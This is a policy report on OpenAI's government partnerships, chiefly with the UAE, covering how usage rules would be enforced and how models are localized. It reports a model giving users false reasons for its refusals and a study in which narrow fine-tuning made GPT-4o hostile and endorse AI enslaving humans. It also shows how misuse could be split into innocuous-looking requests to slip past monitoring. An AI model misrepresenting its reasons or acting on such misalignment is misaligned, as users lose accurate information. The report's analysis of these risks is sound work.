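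If officials almost never overruled the AI across thousands of applications, either the AI would be extremely good or nobody would be checking its answers. The Department of Government Enablement, which leads the project, could look at how often officials overrule it. An importer whose shipment was wrongly refused would also have reason to complain. OpenAI may see less than either, because it wouldn't necessarily learn what an official did with the AI's answer, though it presumably handles the requests, since Stanciuc says the pilot runs through its local inference service. If OpenAI did find a problem, it could change the tool well before it needed to cut anyone off, for example by making officials explain a sample of their approvals.

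The same system would matter much more if the government used it for residence permits. Nearly 90% of the UAE's residents are foreigners, according to the Congressional Research Service, and they could lose their homes and jobs if refused a permit. The usage policies list migration as a sensitive area, but they would still require only human review.

### Police analysis of social media

Suppose a police force in the UAE wanted a model to read public posts and flag people who insult the government. Using the service without OpenAI's prior approval would break the rules, whatever the police were looking for.

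OpenAI ought to refuse. The usage policies ban profiling, and the national security principles ban retaliation against people for exercising their rights. The police could reply that the posts were crimes under the penal code and the cybercrime law, and that every search had legal authority. OpenAI would answer this better by citing its promise not to deploy powerful AI "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use than by relying on the disputed word "lawful". In a country without independent courts, it is hard to name an actor who could oversee the police.

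If the police didn't ask, OpenAI might never know. They could use an ordinary account and split the job into harmless-looking requests, such as translating posts, summarizing them and sorting them by tone. Companies do the same to find out what customers think of their products. OpenAI monitors for violations and might notice a pattern, particularly if the prompts mentioned arrests. But the people under surveillance wouldn't know that a model had read their posts, and the UAE has hardly any independent civil society that could investigate. A leak from inside the police would probably be the best chance of exposure.

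OpenAI could then close the accounts, but the police would keep any list of names they had already made. The police could also move the work to a model they run themselves.

The rules on surveillance abroad are less clear. OpenAI defines domestic surveillance as monitoring people within the government's own jurisdiction. That definition protects the UAE's foreign residents as well as its citizens, but not an exile in London. The government would still need approval to monitor exiles, because that counts as intelligence work, and the general bans on profiling in OpenAI's usage policies would apply unless OpenAI granted an exception.

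### A chatbot for officials

OpenAI and G42 were reportedly working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government's own use. Most of the tasks officials would give it, such as drafting letters or summarizing long reports, are unobjectionable and need no special permission.

Breaches are hard to detect because one chatbot serves many purposes. A clerk in the transport department can ask it to summarize a file about a bus contract, and a state security officer can ask it to summarize a file about an activist and draft an arrest request. The officer's use needs OpenAI's approval under the law enforcement rule, although the software and the type of task are the same. Anyone monitoring for breaches would have to know who was using the chatbot and for what purpose.

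Governments want their data to stay private, usually for good reasons, but the less OpenAI sees of the conversations, the less it can enforce its rules. It could reduce the problem by selling each department a separate account, so that it could suspend one without cutting off the others, and by excluding the security services unless it had approved their use. It isn't public whether the UAE version works like this.

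### What enforcement would take

OpenAI's agreement with the US military shows which safeguards the company considers adequate for sensitive work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists OpenAI's full discretion over its safety systems, cloud delivery, security-cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" and contractual protections. In a letter to Amnesty International in May 2026, OpenAI added that technical guardrails would refuse or redirect prohibited requests and that embedded staff would help identify risks. OpenAI said it would "work with the Department to remediate" any breach it found, but the letter doesn't mention ending the agreement.

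Most of what the public knows about the Abu Dhabi agreements comes from official summaries, so outsiders can't check whether the agreements include any of these protections. The British memorandum is public and a newspaper described Chile's in detail, but neither is binding, so they are unlikely to include penalties. The terms that matter are in the service contracts, and residents would need to see at least the use restrictions in them to know when their government had broken them.

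In a May 2025 paper on security in country deals, OpenAI promises "continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models and systems. This is mainly protection against theft and sabotage. Preventing someone from copying a model doesn't show OpenAI what a police officer is asking it. OpenAI also accepts in its national security principles that its own visibility may "appropriately be limited" for some of the most sensitive deployments.

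OpenAI has even less control over open-weight models. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) made the company's open-weight models part of OpenAI for Countries. A government that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to send OpenAI any requests, and OpenAI can't switch it off. The only restraints are the license and the model's training, and the government can retrain the model.

If OpenAI finds a serious problem, it can withhold access under the usage policies. Under the national security principles, it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment". This seems a hard standard to meet, since a single bad case might be neither sustained nor systemic.

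OpenAI has not mentioned ending a country deal over misuse in its published rules or its statements about them. It stepped back from data centers in Norway and Britain, but there is no sign that either government had misused its models. The lack of a public example isn't strong evidence that OpenAI has never ended a deal over misuse, because it may not publish such decisions. It wants its decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", but it promises to share the precedents only "with the company", which would not reassure many people outside it.

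In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI says it shouldn't police governments at all. It leaves that job to elected officials and public institutions, and offers democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. This division of labor is sensible in Germany or Canada, where a parliament can summon a minister, but it does little for people in the UAE, where the help would need an independent overseer to receive it.

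### The case for selling to the UAE, and the case against

When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, it argued that the program would help counter China's influence. There is decent evidence for part of this. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who studies the spread of Chinese surveillance technology, told Computer Weekly that American involvement would reduce the UAE's use of Chinese technology. It had already done so once, when the UAE cut ties with Huawei to satisfy Microsoft, which was investing $1.5 billion in G42. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, also lists aligning Gulf infrastructure with American technology as an aim of these partnerships.

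The UAE could still get AI if OpenAI refused to work with it. Governments in the Middle East and Asia have been running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, because data rules kept them from using services hosted abroad. OpenAI at least has rules, and operating the service locally gives it some chance of enforcing them. If OpenAI stayed away, people in the UAE would also lose benefits such as faster permits and perhaps better schools.

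The Huawei episode is the best evidence that access to American technology gives leverage, but the UAE's concession served American security and didn't require it to release a prisoner or change its cybercrime law. The State Department found no significant change in the country's human rights situation in 2024, the first full year after OpenAI and G42 became partners. A software partnership can't fairly be expected to reform a monarchy in a year, but supporters of engagement still need an example where it has helped someone in prison. OpenAI also has less leverage while it is seeking money from the region, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that it was doing so when it signed the November agreements.

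Critics expect the technology to make repression worse. Jan Völkel, a University of Ottawa professor who follows the region for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, told Computer Weekly that the UAE had invested in AI partly "for increased repression", including more efficient surveillance of journalists and critics online. This was a forecast, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's models have had that effect. The mechanism is plausible, though, because reading millions of posts used to take many people and a language model removes most of that labor.

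Weber also expects the Chinese systems already in the UAE's surveillance network to stay for some time. OpenAI's technology would then supplement them, which weakens the claim that it keeps worse suppliers out. Human Rights Watch also warns that the UAE has a long-term strategy to improve its image abroad while preventing scrutiny of abuses. Altman's praise for the "bold, global standard" that Abu Dhabi is setting helps that strategy, whether or not he intends it to.

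The argument for engagement is much stronger for some uses than for others. Checking food imports helps people and gives the security services little that is new. For police and intelligence work, the benefits to residents are doubtful, OpenAI can see the least of how its models are used, and a mistake could put someone in prison for life. OpenAI's rules already let it sell its AI for import checks and refuse to sell it to the police. The police could still use a Chinese model, but OpenAI wouldn't be helping them. It would also give up little influence, since there is no sign that it has any over how the police treat critics. If OpenAI published its refusals, even without details, outsiders could see whether it has ever turned away a customer because of its rules.

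## How is a model adapted to a country, and what is allowed to change?

Governments also want a say in what the AI tells people. Many of their requests are harmless, such as better Estonian or answers that fit the tenth-grade curriculum. A request to leave out the opposition's arguments is far more serious, but a developer would use the same tools to carry it out.

The main tools, roughly from the lightest change to the heaviest, are standing instructions, lookup of local documents, filters and post-training. A country version can combine them. OpenAI hasn't said which it used for the version it piloted with Estonian students.

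### Standing instructions

The simplest way to adapt a chatbot is to write instructions for how it should behave. The chatbot's software puts these instructions before the conversation, so the model processes them before every reply. A school's instructions might tell the model to answer in Estonian, give hints before solutions and assume the student is 16.

Instructions like these can change the language, the tone, the role the chatbot plays and the topics it avoids. They can't add much knowledge, because a page of text is too short to hold a curriculum. Someone can write them in an afternoon and change them in minutes. The only running cost is the computing needed to process some extra text with each reply.

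Users normally don't see the instructions and, as OpenAI (2025) writes in the Model Spec, "may not be aware" of them. Determined users can sometimes get a model to reveal or ignore its instructions, so a government that badly wanted to keep a topic out of the model's answers would be unwise to rely on instructions alone.

### Looking up local documents

A developer can also connect the model to a library of documents, such as a curriculum or a legal code, without changing the model itself. Software splits the documents into short passages and indexes them by meaning. When a student asks about photosynthesis, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and sends them to the model with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages.

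This works well for facts that differ between countries or change often, since a ministry can replace an outdated page without retraining anything. Most of the cost is staff time spent collecting the documents and keeping them current. Abu Dhabi's permit pilot appears to use something similar, because it links each assessment to the written rule behind it.

If the chatbot shows which passages it used, users can easily see the adaptation, but not which documents the ministry left out. With a history library that held only approved textbooks, the chatbot would cite its sources correctly but give only one side of the story.

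OpenAI's Model Spec gives retrieved documents no authority by default, so the model should use them as information and ignore any orders in them. For example, a sentence in a textbook telling the AI to praise the president should have no effect. A ministry that wanted the praise would have to request it in the standing instructions, where OpenAI would have a better chance of finding it.

### Filters

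A filter is a separate program that checks questions before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. It may use a list of banned words or a small AI model trained to recognize a category of content. When the filter finds a match, the software can block the message, show a fixed reply instead, or have the model try again.

Filters can remove content but can't teach the model anything about a country. They use a small model, which needs far less computing than the main one. Deciding what counts as a match is harder. A filter meant to catch the promotion of homosexuality would probably block some questions about HIV and miss some slang, especially in dialects with little training data.

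Whether users notice a change depends on what the developer decides to show them. A chatbot can display a message saying that it has blocked something and why, or it can give a different answer without saying so.

Filters also complicate OpenAI's promises about model behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that the Spec describes the model, while the product around it has other layers, such as monitoring and policy enforcement. A model could therefore follow the Spec perfectly and a filter could still censor the answer a user receives.

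### Post-training on local examples

Post-training changes the model itself. People from the country write good answers to typical questions, or pick the better of two answers from the model. A training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make similar answers more likely, and repeats this over many examples. Afterward, the model answers in the new way without being told to.

The method suits things that are hard to write down as rules, such as a dialect or a good teacher's way of encouraging a student. It can also change which opinions the model presents as obvious, and its effects may spread beyond the examples. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can learn the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. For example, training a model to be polite about one royal family might make it more deferential to governments in general.

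Post-training costs much more than the lighter methods. The developer has to collect examples, run the training and test the result. New models come out often, and the developer may have to repeat this work for each one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and released a new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. A country that had paid to adapt GPT-5.1 would have had to pay for more tuning or stay on an old model.

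Users have almost no way to notice changes made through post-training, because the answers read like any others, with no hidden text to extract and no blocked message. They could compare answers with those from another version, but only if they already suspected something. Of all the methods, post-training would give a government the most consistent political line and would be the hardest for outsiders to check.

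### The rules of February 2026

OpenAI's localization rules, dated February 6, 2026, set some limits on every deployment of its models and include further promises for the products it offers directly to consumers.

The Model Spec's red-line principles limit every deployment. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms, including violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It will not let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

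The principle about manipulation matters most for what a chatbot says, but OpenAI gives no test for when slanted answers become manipulation. A public chatbot that hid every criticism of the country's ruler would be hard to reconcile with the principle, but a tool that helps officials write in the government's voice probably wouldn't break it, since press offices already do that.

For ChatGPT and other products that it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI makes these additional promises:

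- People will have easy access to trustworthy information that matters for their safety.
- Localization will not override the Model Spec's binding rules. ChatGPT can use a different language or tone in each country, but localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".
- When ChatGPT leaves something out because of a legal requirement, it will say so in each affected response, with the type of information and the reason. It won't reveal the missing content. It will also mark anything it has added.

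The promise about additions is relevant because some governments require them. Singapore, one of OpenAI's partners, can order online platforms to attach corrections to statements that a minister considers false.

The line between language and substance is often clear enough. A ChatGPT for the UAE could write "Arabian Gulf" where one for Iran would write "Persian Gulf", and most people would accept that as a difference in wording. The UAE version could not state as settled fact that Abu Musa and the two Tunb islands belong to the UAE, because Iran controls them and claims them too.

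Legal omissions are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise on localization, because removing one side's arguments changes the balance of an answer, even with a notice attached. The Model Spec allows for this by promising that localization will never override OpenAI's more binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February rules mention legal omissions but leave that phrase out of the promise, which makes it sound stronger than it is.

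The exception is partly unavoidable, since a company can't operate openly in a country while ignoring its laws. But a government that wanted a topic removed from ChatGPT could pass a law banning that topic, and OpenAI would then have to comply, fight the ban or withdraw the product. The February rules at least require OpenAI to tell users about the removal, but they don't address what it would do if the law also banned the notice.

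### Whose instructions come first

A model often receives conflicting instructions, for example when a ministry tells it to discuss only import permits and a user asks for a poem. The Model Spec settles such conflicts by giving each instruction one of five levels of authority. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one, and within the same level, later instructions override earlier ones.

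| Level | Who sets it | Example | Can a government customer's instructions override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Bans on helping with catastrophic harm | No |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | Different rules for younger users | No |
| Developer | Whoever builds a product on the model, which can be a ministry | "Discuss only import permits" | Yes, these are its own instructions |
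| User | The person using it, plus some defaults in the Spec | Being objective and not lying | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Tone, and willingness to discuss any topic | Yes, even by implication |

OpenAI's rule "Assume an objective point of view" is at the user level. For factual questions, the model should rely on the best evidence. For moral questions, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but clearly condemn violations of fundamental human rights. When there are several views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and attention in proportion to each view's acceptance and evidence.

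A developer can turn this off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model is supposed to argue against it as if that were its own view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It adds that some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies and can lead to action against the developer's account.

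The rule against lying is also only a user-level default. OpenAI gives the example of Fred, a company chatbot whose developer doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI considers it correct for Fred to say it isn't sure. By the same logic, a ministry could tell its chatbot to be vague about whether anyone had adapted it.

OpenAI defends these defaults by saying that only an explicit instruction can change them, which keeps the change "transparent and legible". The change is transparent when users make the request themselves. A developer's instruction is also explicit, but the person reading the answer can't see it. Post-training is an even bigger problem for this defense, because it can slant a model without any instruction.

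Under another rule, "No topic is off limits", the model should not avoid a subject just because it is controversial. OpenAI's example is a question about Tiananmen Square, which the model should answer by describing the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it. But this rule is only a guideline, and the promise about localization covers only principles above that level, so the written rules would allow a localized ChatGPT to decline to discuss a sensitive subject. The objectivity rule partly prevents this by barring third parties from introducing omissions into ChatGPT that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

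The five levels date from September 2025, and the wording of these rules comes from the October 2025 version of the Spec. OpenAI has since updated it twice, in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its release notes. The updates were largely about teenagers, and the August one also covered false premises and being clear about what the model can do. The release notes list no change to the red-line principles, the levels or the objectivity rule in either update, though both included minor edits.

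### The reported UAE version

The best-known test of these rules would be the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and G42 were reportedly developing for the UAE government. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* summarizes Albergotti's February 2026 reporting. OpenAI would use fine-tuning, a form of post-training, to make a chatbot that speaks the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content.

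The claim that the UAE wanted the chatbot to take the monarchy's political line comes from one unnamed person who had worked on the project. It is evidence of what the UAE hoped for, but it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. A "political line" could also range from using the rulers' proper titles to defending the mass trial of dissidents. Still, the claim is plausible because the UAE imprisons people for criticizing the government online.

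The global ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE. OpenAI would adapt it to local law and notify users when content broke the rules. This matches the February promises for consumer products, so its users would know that something was missing.

The Decoder comments that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects. That is plausible for a chatbot that a whole country uses, but less obvious for one that only officials use. Officials could still be a large audience, though. Gulf News reported that Abu Dhabi alone planned to train 20,000 government employees in AI by the end of 2026.

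There is no public sign that the government version has launched. The state news agency's account of the four November agreements doesn't mention a specially tuned ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that Abu Dhabi's plan for an AI-run administration consisted only of the food-import pilot at that point.

The permit project may have grown out of the talks that Albergotti described. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) cites a senior Abu Dhabi official who dates the start of the partnership to early 2026, which roughly fits the timing of those talks. But ministries could also be using a tuned chatbot that nobody has announced, and the five-year agreement with Inception42 would be a convenient way to supply one.

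### One question, three answers

Suppose a country bans promoting gay rights. A user there asks why people support same-sex marriage, and whether supporting it in public could get them into trouble.

In the global ChatGPT, with no changes for local law, the user should get a full answer. The model would give the main arguments for same-sex marriage, such as equal treatment and legal protection for couples and their children. It would probably add the main arguments against it, such as religious teaching and tradition, and it wouldn't take a side. Then it would explain the local law and the penalties. If the user went on to ask whether the state should jail people for being gay, the model might take a clearer position, because OpenAI wants it to condemn violations of fundamental rights. (OpenAI's own examples are genocide and slavery, so it is uncertain how the model would classify this one.)

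To adapt ChatGPT to local law, OpenAI first has to decide what the law forbids. Explaining the penalties is surely not promotion, and OpenAI promises to keep that kind of safety information available. Listing the arguments for same-sex marriage might count as promotion. If OpenAI's lawyers think it does, ChatGPT leaves them out and tells the user that it has omitted arguments for same-sex marriage because of a legal restriction. The user doesn't learn the arguments, but knows that they exist and can look for them elsewhere.

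OpenAI would then have to decide whether ChatGPT should keep the arguments against. If it kept them, the answer would amount to the government's position with a notice attached. If it dropped them too, the user would learn less, but the answer would stay balanced. That seems closer to the promise about the balance of facts, although the February rules don't settle the question.

A government-commissioned version could answer very differently. The ministry might instruct the model to say that same-sex marriage conflicts with national values and to give no arguments for it. Because objectivity is only a default, the model should comply. The user would get a fluent, one-sided answer, and none of OpenAI's published rules would clearly require notifying the user. With post-training, the ministry could get the same answer without an instruction.

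Even if only officials use this version, it can still affect other people. A health ministry employee might ask it to help write a leaflet on HIV prevention. If the model has learned to avoid discussing homosexuality, the draft could leave out advice for gay men, and neither the employee nor the leaflet's readers would know why.

Some limits would remain even here. If an official asked the model to search medical files and list people who might be gay, the red-line principle on persecution would apply, and the model should refuse regardless of what the ministry had told it. OpenAI's rules are much stricter about using AI to find and punish people than about using it to give them slanted answers.

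### Who the strongest promises leave out

The promises about balance and legal notices apply when OpenAI offers a product directly to consumers, but they may not apply when a government builds its own version or buys one for its staff. The February rules are easy to misread on this point because OpenAI first says they "apply everywhere our models are deployed" and only later limits the stronger promises to consumer products.

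In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises, but doesn't require them to, because doing so "may not make sense in all cases". OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience.

This is reasonable for most customers. An airline's chatbot doesn't need to discuss elections, and an app for practicing debates has to argue one side. OpenAI would rule out many useful products if it demanded full objectivity from every developer.

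OpenAI says it gives developers broad freedom because those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". This reasoning works much less well for governments. A government doesn't compete for its officials, and they can't switch to another ministry's chatbot even if its answers are better. Pointing people to the ordinary ChatGPT helps only if they are free to use it for the task and know they have a reason to.

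The gap also exists outside monarchies. The Estonian students' version is part of ChatGPT Edu, which under the Spec's wording is a subscription for an organization, so the consumer promises are only encouraged. OpenAI hasn't said publicly that it would hold this version to the higher standard anyway, though it might argue that it would because it tailored the version itself. Malta's scheme gives people ChatGPT Plus, a consumer product, so the strongest promises should cover it.

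OpenAI could close most of the gap by applying the promises on balance and notices to any version that a government offers to the public, including in schools, while leaving businesses as free as they are now. For tools that only officials use, it could require an on-screen notice that the ministry has adapted the model, with a list of the restricted subjects. This would take almost no work, and the health ministry's employee would know to check the leaflet elsewhere.

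## Do adapted models still give the same facts?

OpenAI promises that localization won't change the substance or balance of facts, but nobody seems to have published an independent test of a country version. Students in Estonia are using one, but the research on it is about learning. The UAE government version that Albergotti described may not have launched.

Related research can show how models behave under state content rules, whether changing the language changes the answers, and whether training on one subject affects others, though it can't show what OpenAI has done for any country. The research suggests that a developer could adapt a model's language and tone while keeping its facts fixed, but only with deliberate effort and testing.

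### Models built under state content rules

China has the clearest national rules on what a model may output. Since August 2023, it has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines national unity, and developers must pass a security assessment before release. OpenAI works under different laws, so Chinese models are an example of heavy political restriction but don't show how a ChatGPT for the UAE would behave.

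*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions. The American models refused less than 3%.

The wrong answers matter more here than the refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

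Some of this may be ordinary error, since two of the Chinese models were completely wrong only about 8% of the time. But general weakness can't explain the refusals, because the gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu also found that a model's country of origin made more difference than the language of the question. They caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the gap.

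A newer study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the country in the question. The researchers wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent politics, such as help with organizing a petition, and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

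| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people mobilize others, even in support of the government. They refused 54% of requests to organize something pro-government but only 24% of requests to express a pro-government opinion. An auditor who tested only criticism of the government would miss this pattern. The American models also refused more often when requests were about China, although Chinese rules don't bind their developers.

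When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers were deflections, such as sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would make the models seem more helpful in Chinese than they were.

Omissions are even harder to count. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals, but the model's visible reasoning often contained material that the final answer dropped or reframed. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call this soft censorship and use "hard censorship" for refusals and error messages. They asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to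 the developer's home audience, and each model usually showed only one of the two kinds. A country version of ChatGPT could therefore refuse very rarely and still leave out a great deal.

Restrictions can also reach people outside the country that wanted them. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots, questioned in Chinese from accounts set to New York, all followed Beijing's official narratives. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. If OpenAI trained a political line into the UAE version's weights, that line might also appear in its English answers.

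*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 true claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Encouragingly, ten of the models complied with requests involving these claims nearly as often as with requests involving harmless political ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). A model can evidently be cautious about politics in general without being more cautious about criticism of a particular government.

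### The ordinary version is not a neutral baseline

Global models are already less critical of some governments than of others, so the global ChatGPT is not a neutral standard for judging a country version.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including one from Meta. In March 2026, the Board asked the models in English, from an Australian internet address, for protest flyers and satirical poems about authorities in ten places. The models refused 14% of the requests about five places where people can criticize the government freely and 34% of those about five countries that punish criticism. These five countries include Saudi Arabia and Thailand, whose laws did not apply to a user in Australia.

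OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was among the most even-handed models. It refused 24% of requests about the restrictive countries and 23% of requests about the others, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%. The exact figures are uncertain, because another table in the same document implies that GPT-5.2 refused more than 23% of the second group. A higher rate for that group would still mean that GPT-5.2 didn't give the restrictive governments extra protection.

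The models' explanations for refusing often misinformed users, although the refusals alone don't show this, because declining to write a flyer is different from hiding a fact. Claude Sonnet 4 told users that it didn't make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made them about Donald Trump and King Charles. This is a problem for OpenAI's promise to tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, because a model that writes the notice may invent the reason. The notice would be more reliable if OpenAI's software generated it from a record of the restriction that applied.

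### A change of language can change the balance

Even if OpenAI adapted ChatGPT only by changing its language, the balance of its answers might shift. A model draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question, and in some languages governments write or control much of that text.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of web text for training models with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language part, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% for some keywords. Most of the matching documents weren't on known government or news sites, so blocking those sites wouldn't remove them.

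The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open model, on news scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted documents answered that China is a democratic country. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but by less.

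Of the research so far, this experiment comes closest to adapting a model with national text. It is a limited guide to OpenAI's work, because Llama 2 is an old, fairly small model that had been trained on little Chinese, and the extra training used raw text instead of sample answers. Still, a ministry that offered its state news archive to improve a model's language skills might also be passing on the state's political views. Novels and everyday conversations would probably be safer.

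Commercial models show a similar pattern without any adaptation. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which, and 75% of the time they judged the answer given in Chinese more favorable to the government. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. When an AI model did the judging, the figure was higher for the newer GPT-4o (84%) than for GPT-3.5 (73%).

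To see whether this holds beyond China, Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries where at least 70% of the speakers of the country's main language live. They include several OpenAI partners, such as Estonia, Greece and Kazakhstan. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favored its government compared with their answers in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical of the government. This is only a correlation, but the researchers got the same result when they repeated the comparison with newer models.

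The UAE isn't among the 37, because Arabic speakers live in more than 20 countries. That spread may weaken any one government's influence on Arabic answers, though text from several governments that restrict the press could still push them in a similar direction. Smaller languages are more exposed to state influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web training data in Uyghur.

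A more favorable answer may be entirely true but include only the flattering facts, which is why OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts matters as much as its promise about their substance. If the slant comes from the training data, OpenAI could say with some justification that localization didn't add it, but a student who asks only in Kazakh still gets the slanted answer.

### What tests of Gulf-built models measure

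Several Gulf states have supported their own Arabic models, but tests of these models mostly measure safety or cultural fit rather than factual accuracy. They therefore provide limited evidence about whether a UAE version of ChatGPT would give accurate answers.

*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the first of these can go wrong. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Jais, 5,799 questions in Arabic. Jais comes from G42's company Inception and MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi university where most of the researchers worked. GPT-4o judged each answer to the politically sensitive questions twice, once from the government's viewpoint and once from the opposition's.

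One question was whether the Lebanese government ignored corruption for personal gain. Jais's answer was that this was untrue and that the government was acting against corrupt officials. That answer counted as safe for the government and unsafe for the opposition. When the researchers reworded the question to ask for examples of the same corruption, Jais supplied them, and the two ratings switched.

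MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave about 3,500 harmful answers, Jais nearly 4,000 and Llama 3 more than 5,700. The totals appear to count both viewpoints, so they aren't shares of the 5,799 questions. GPT-4o had the lowest total, but it also graded the answers. More importantly, a developer could lower a model's total by shortening its answers. Jais's answers averaged 71 Arabic words, against 179 for GPT-4o, and the study doesn't measure how many relevant facts the shorter answers left out.

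Newer results have the same limitation. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper by the model's developers, reports that the largest version averaged 88.7 on a set of Arabic safety tests, slightly ahead of Falcon-H1-34B, another Abu Dhabi model, at 87.6. The paper also reports checking for bias toward either side of regional disputes, which is worthwhile, but an average across safety tests can't show which facts are missing from an answer about a political prisoner.

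The UAE government has also ranked 11 leading global models on Emirati dialect, customs and values, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place, according to tbreak's *The UAE Asked 11 AIs to Act Emirati*. The ranking is useful for choosing a chatbot that suits Emirati users, but a high score isn't evidence of balance, because a model could describe every Emirati custom correctly and still leave out the opposition's arguments.

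### Matching a model to national values

Governments often want models to reflect national values, and researchers have tried to measure whether they do. The usual method is to give a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of real people.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with survey data from 107 countries and territories. Without special instructions, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The researchers then told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the survey data in 71% to 81% of the countries but didn't help in the rest.

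The result is encouraging because an instruction is easy to write and change. But the comparison used only ten survey questions, on subjects such as religion, trust and homosexuality. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that results of this kind changed with the format of the questions. How closely a model matched a country on some issues didn't predict how closely it matched on others, and telling models to adopt a national perspective had erratic effects. A supplier could therefore choose a question format that made its model look Emirati or Estonian, even if the model didn't behave that way in real conversations.

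Even a model that perfectly matched a population would reflect only its average. A model that matched Emirati citizens would represent only a small minority of the people who live in the UAE.

In many cases, it should still be possible to adapt a model to a country's values without changing the facts it gives. A model could say that most people in a country consider premarital sex wrong, and still give a teenager there the same information about contraception as it would give one in Norway. The survey studies don't test this, because their questions cover only values. To find out, a developer would have to ask the model about both values and facts, before and after adapting it.

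### Side effects of narrow training

Post-training can have large side effects because a model uses the same weights for many subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

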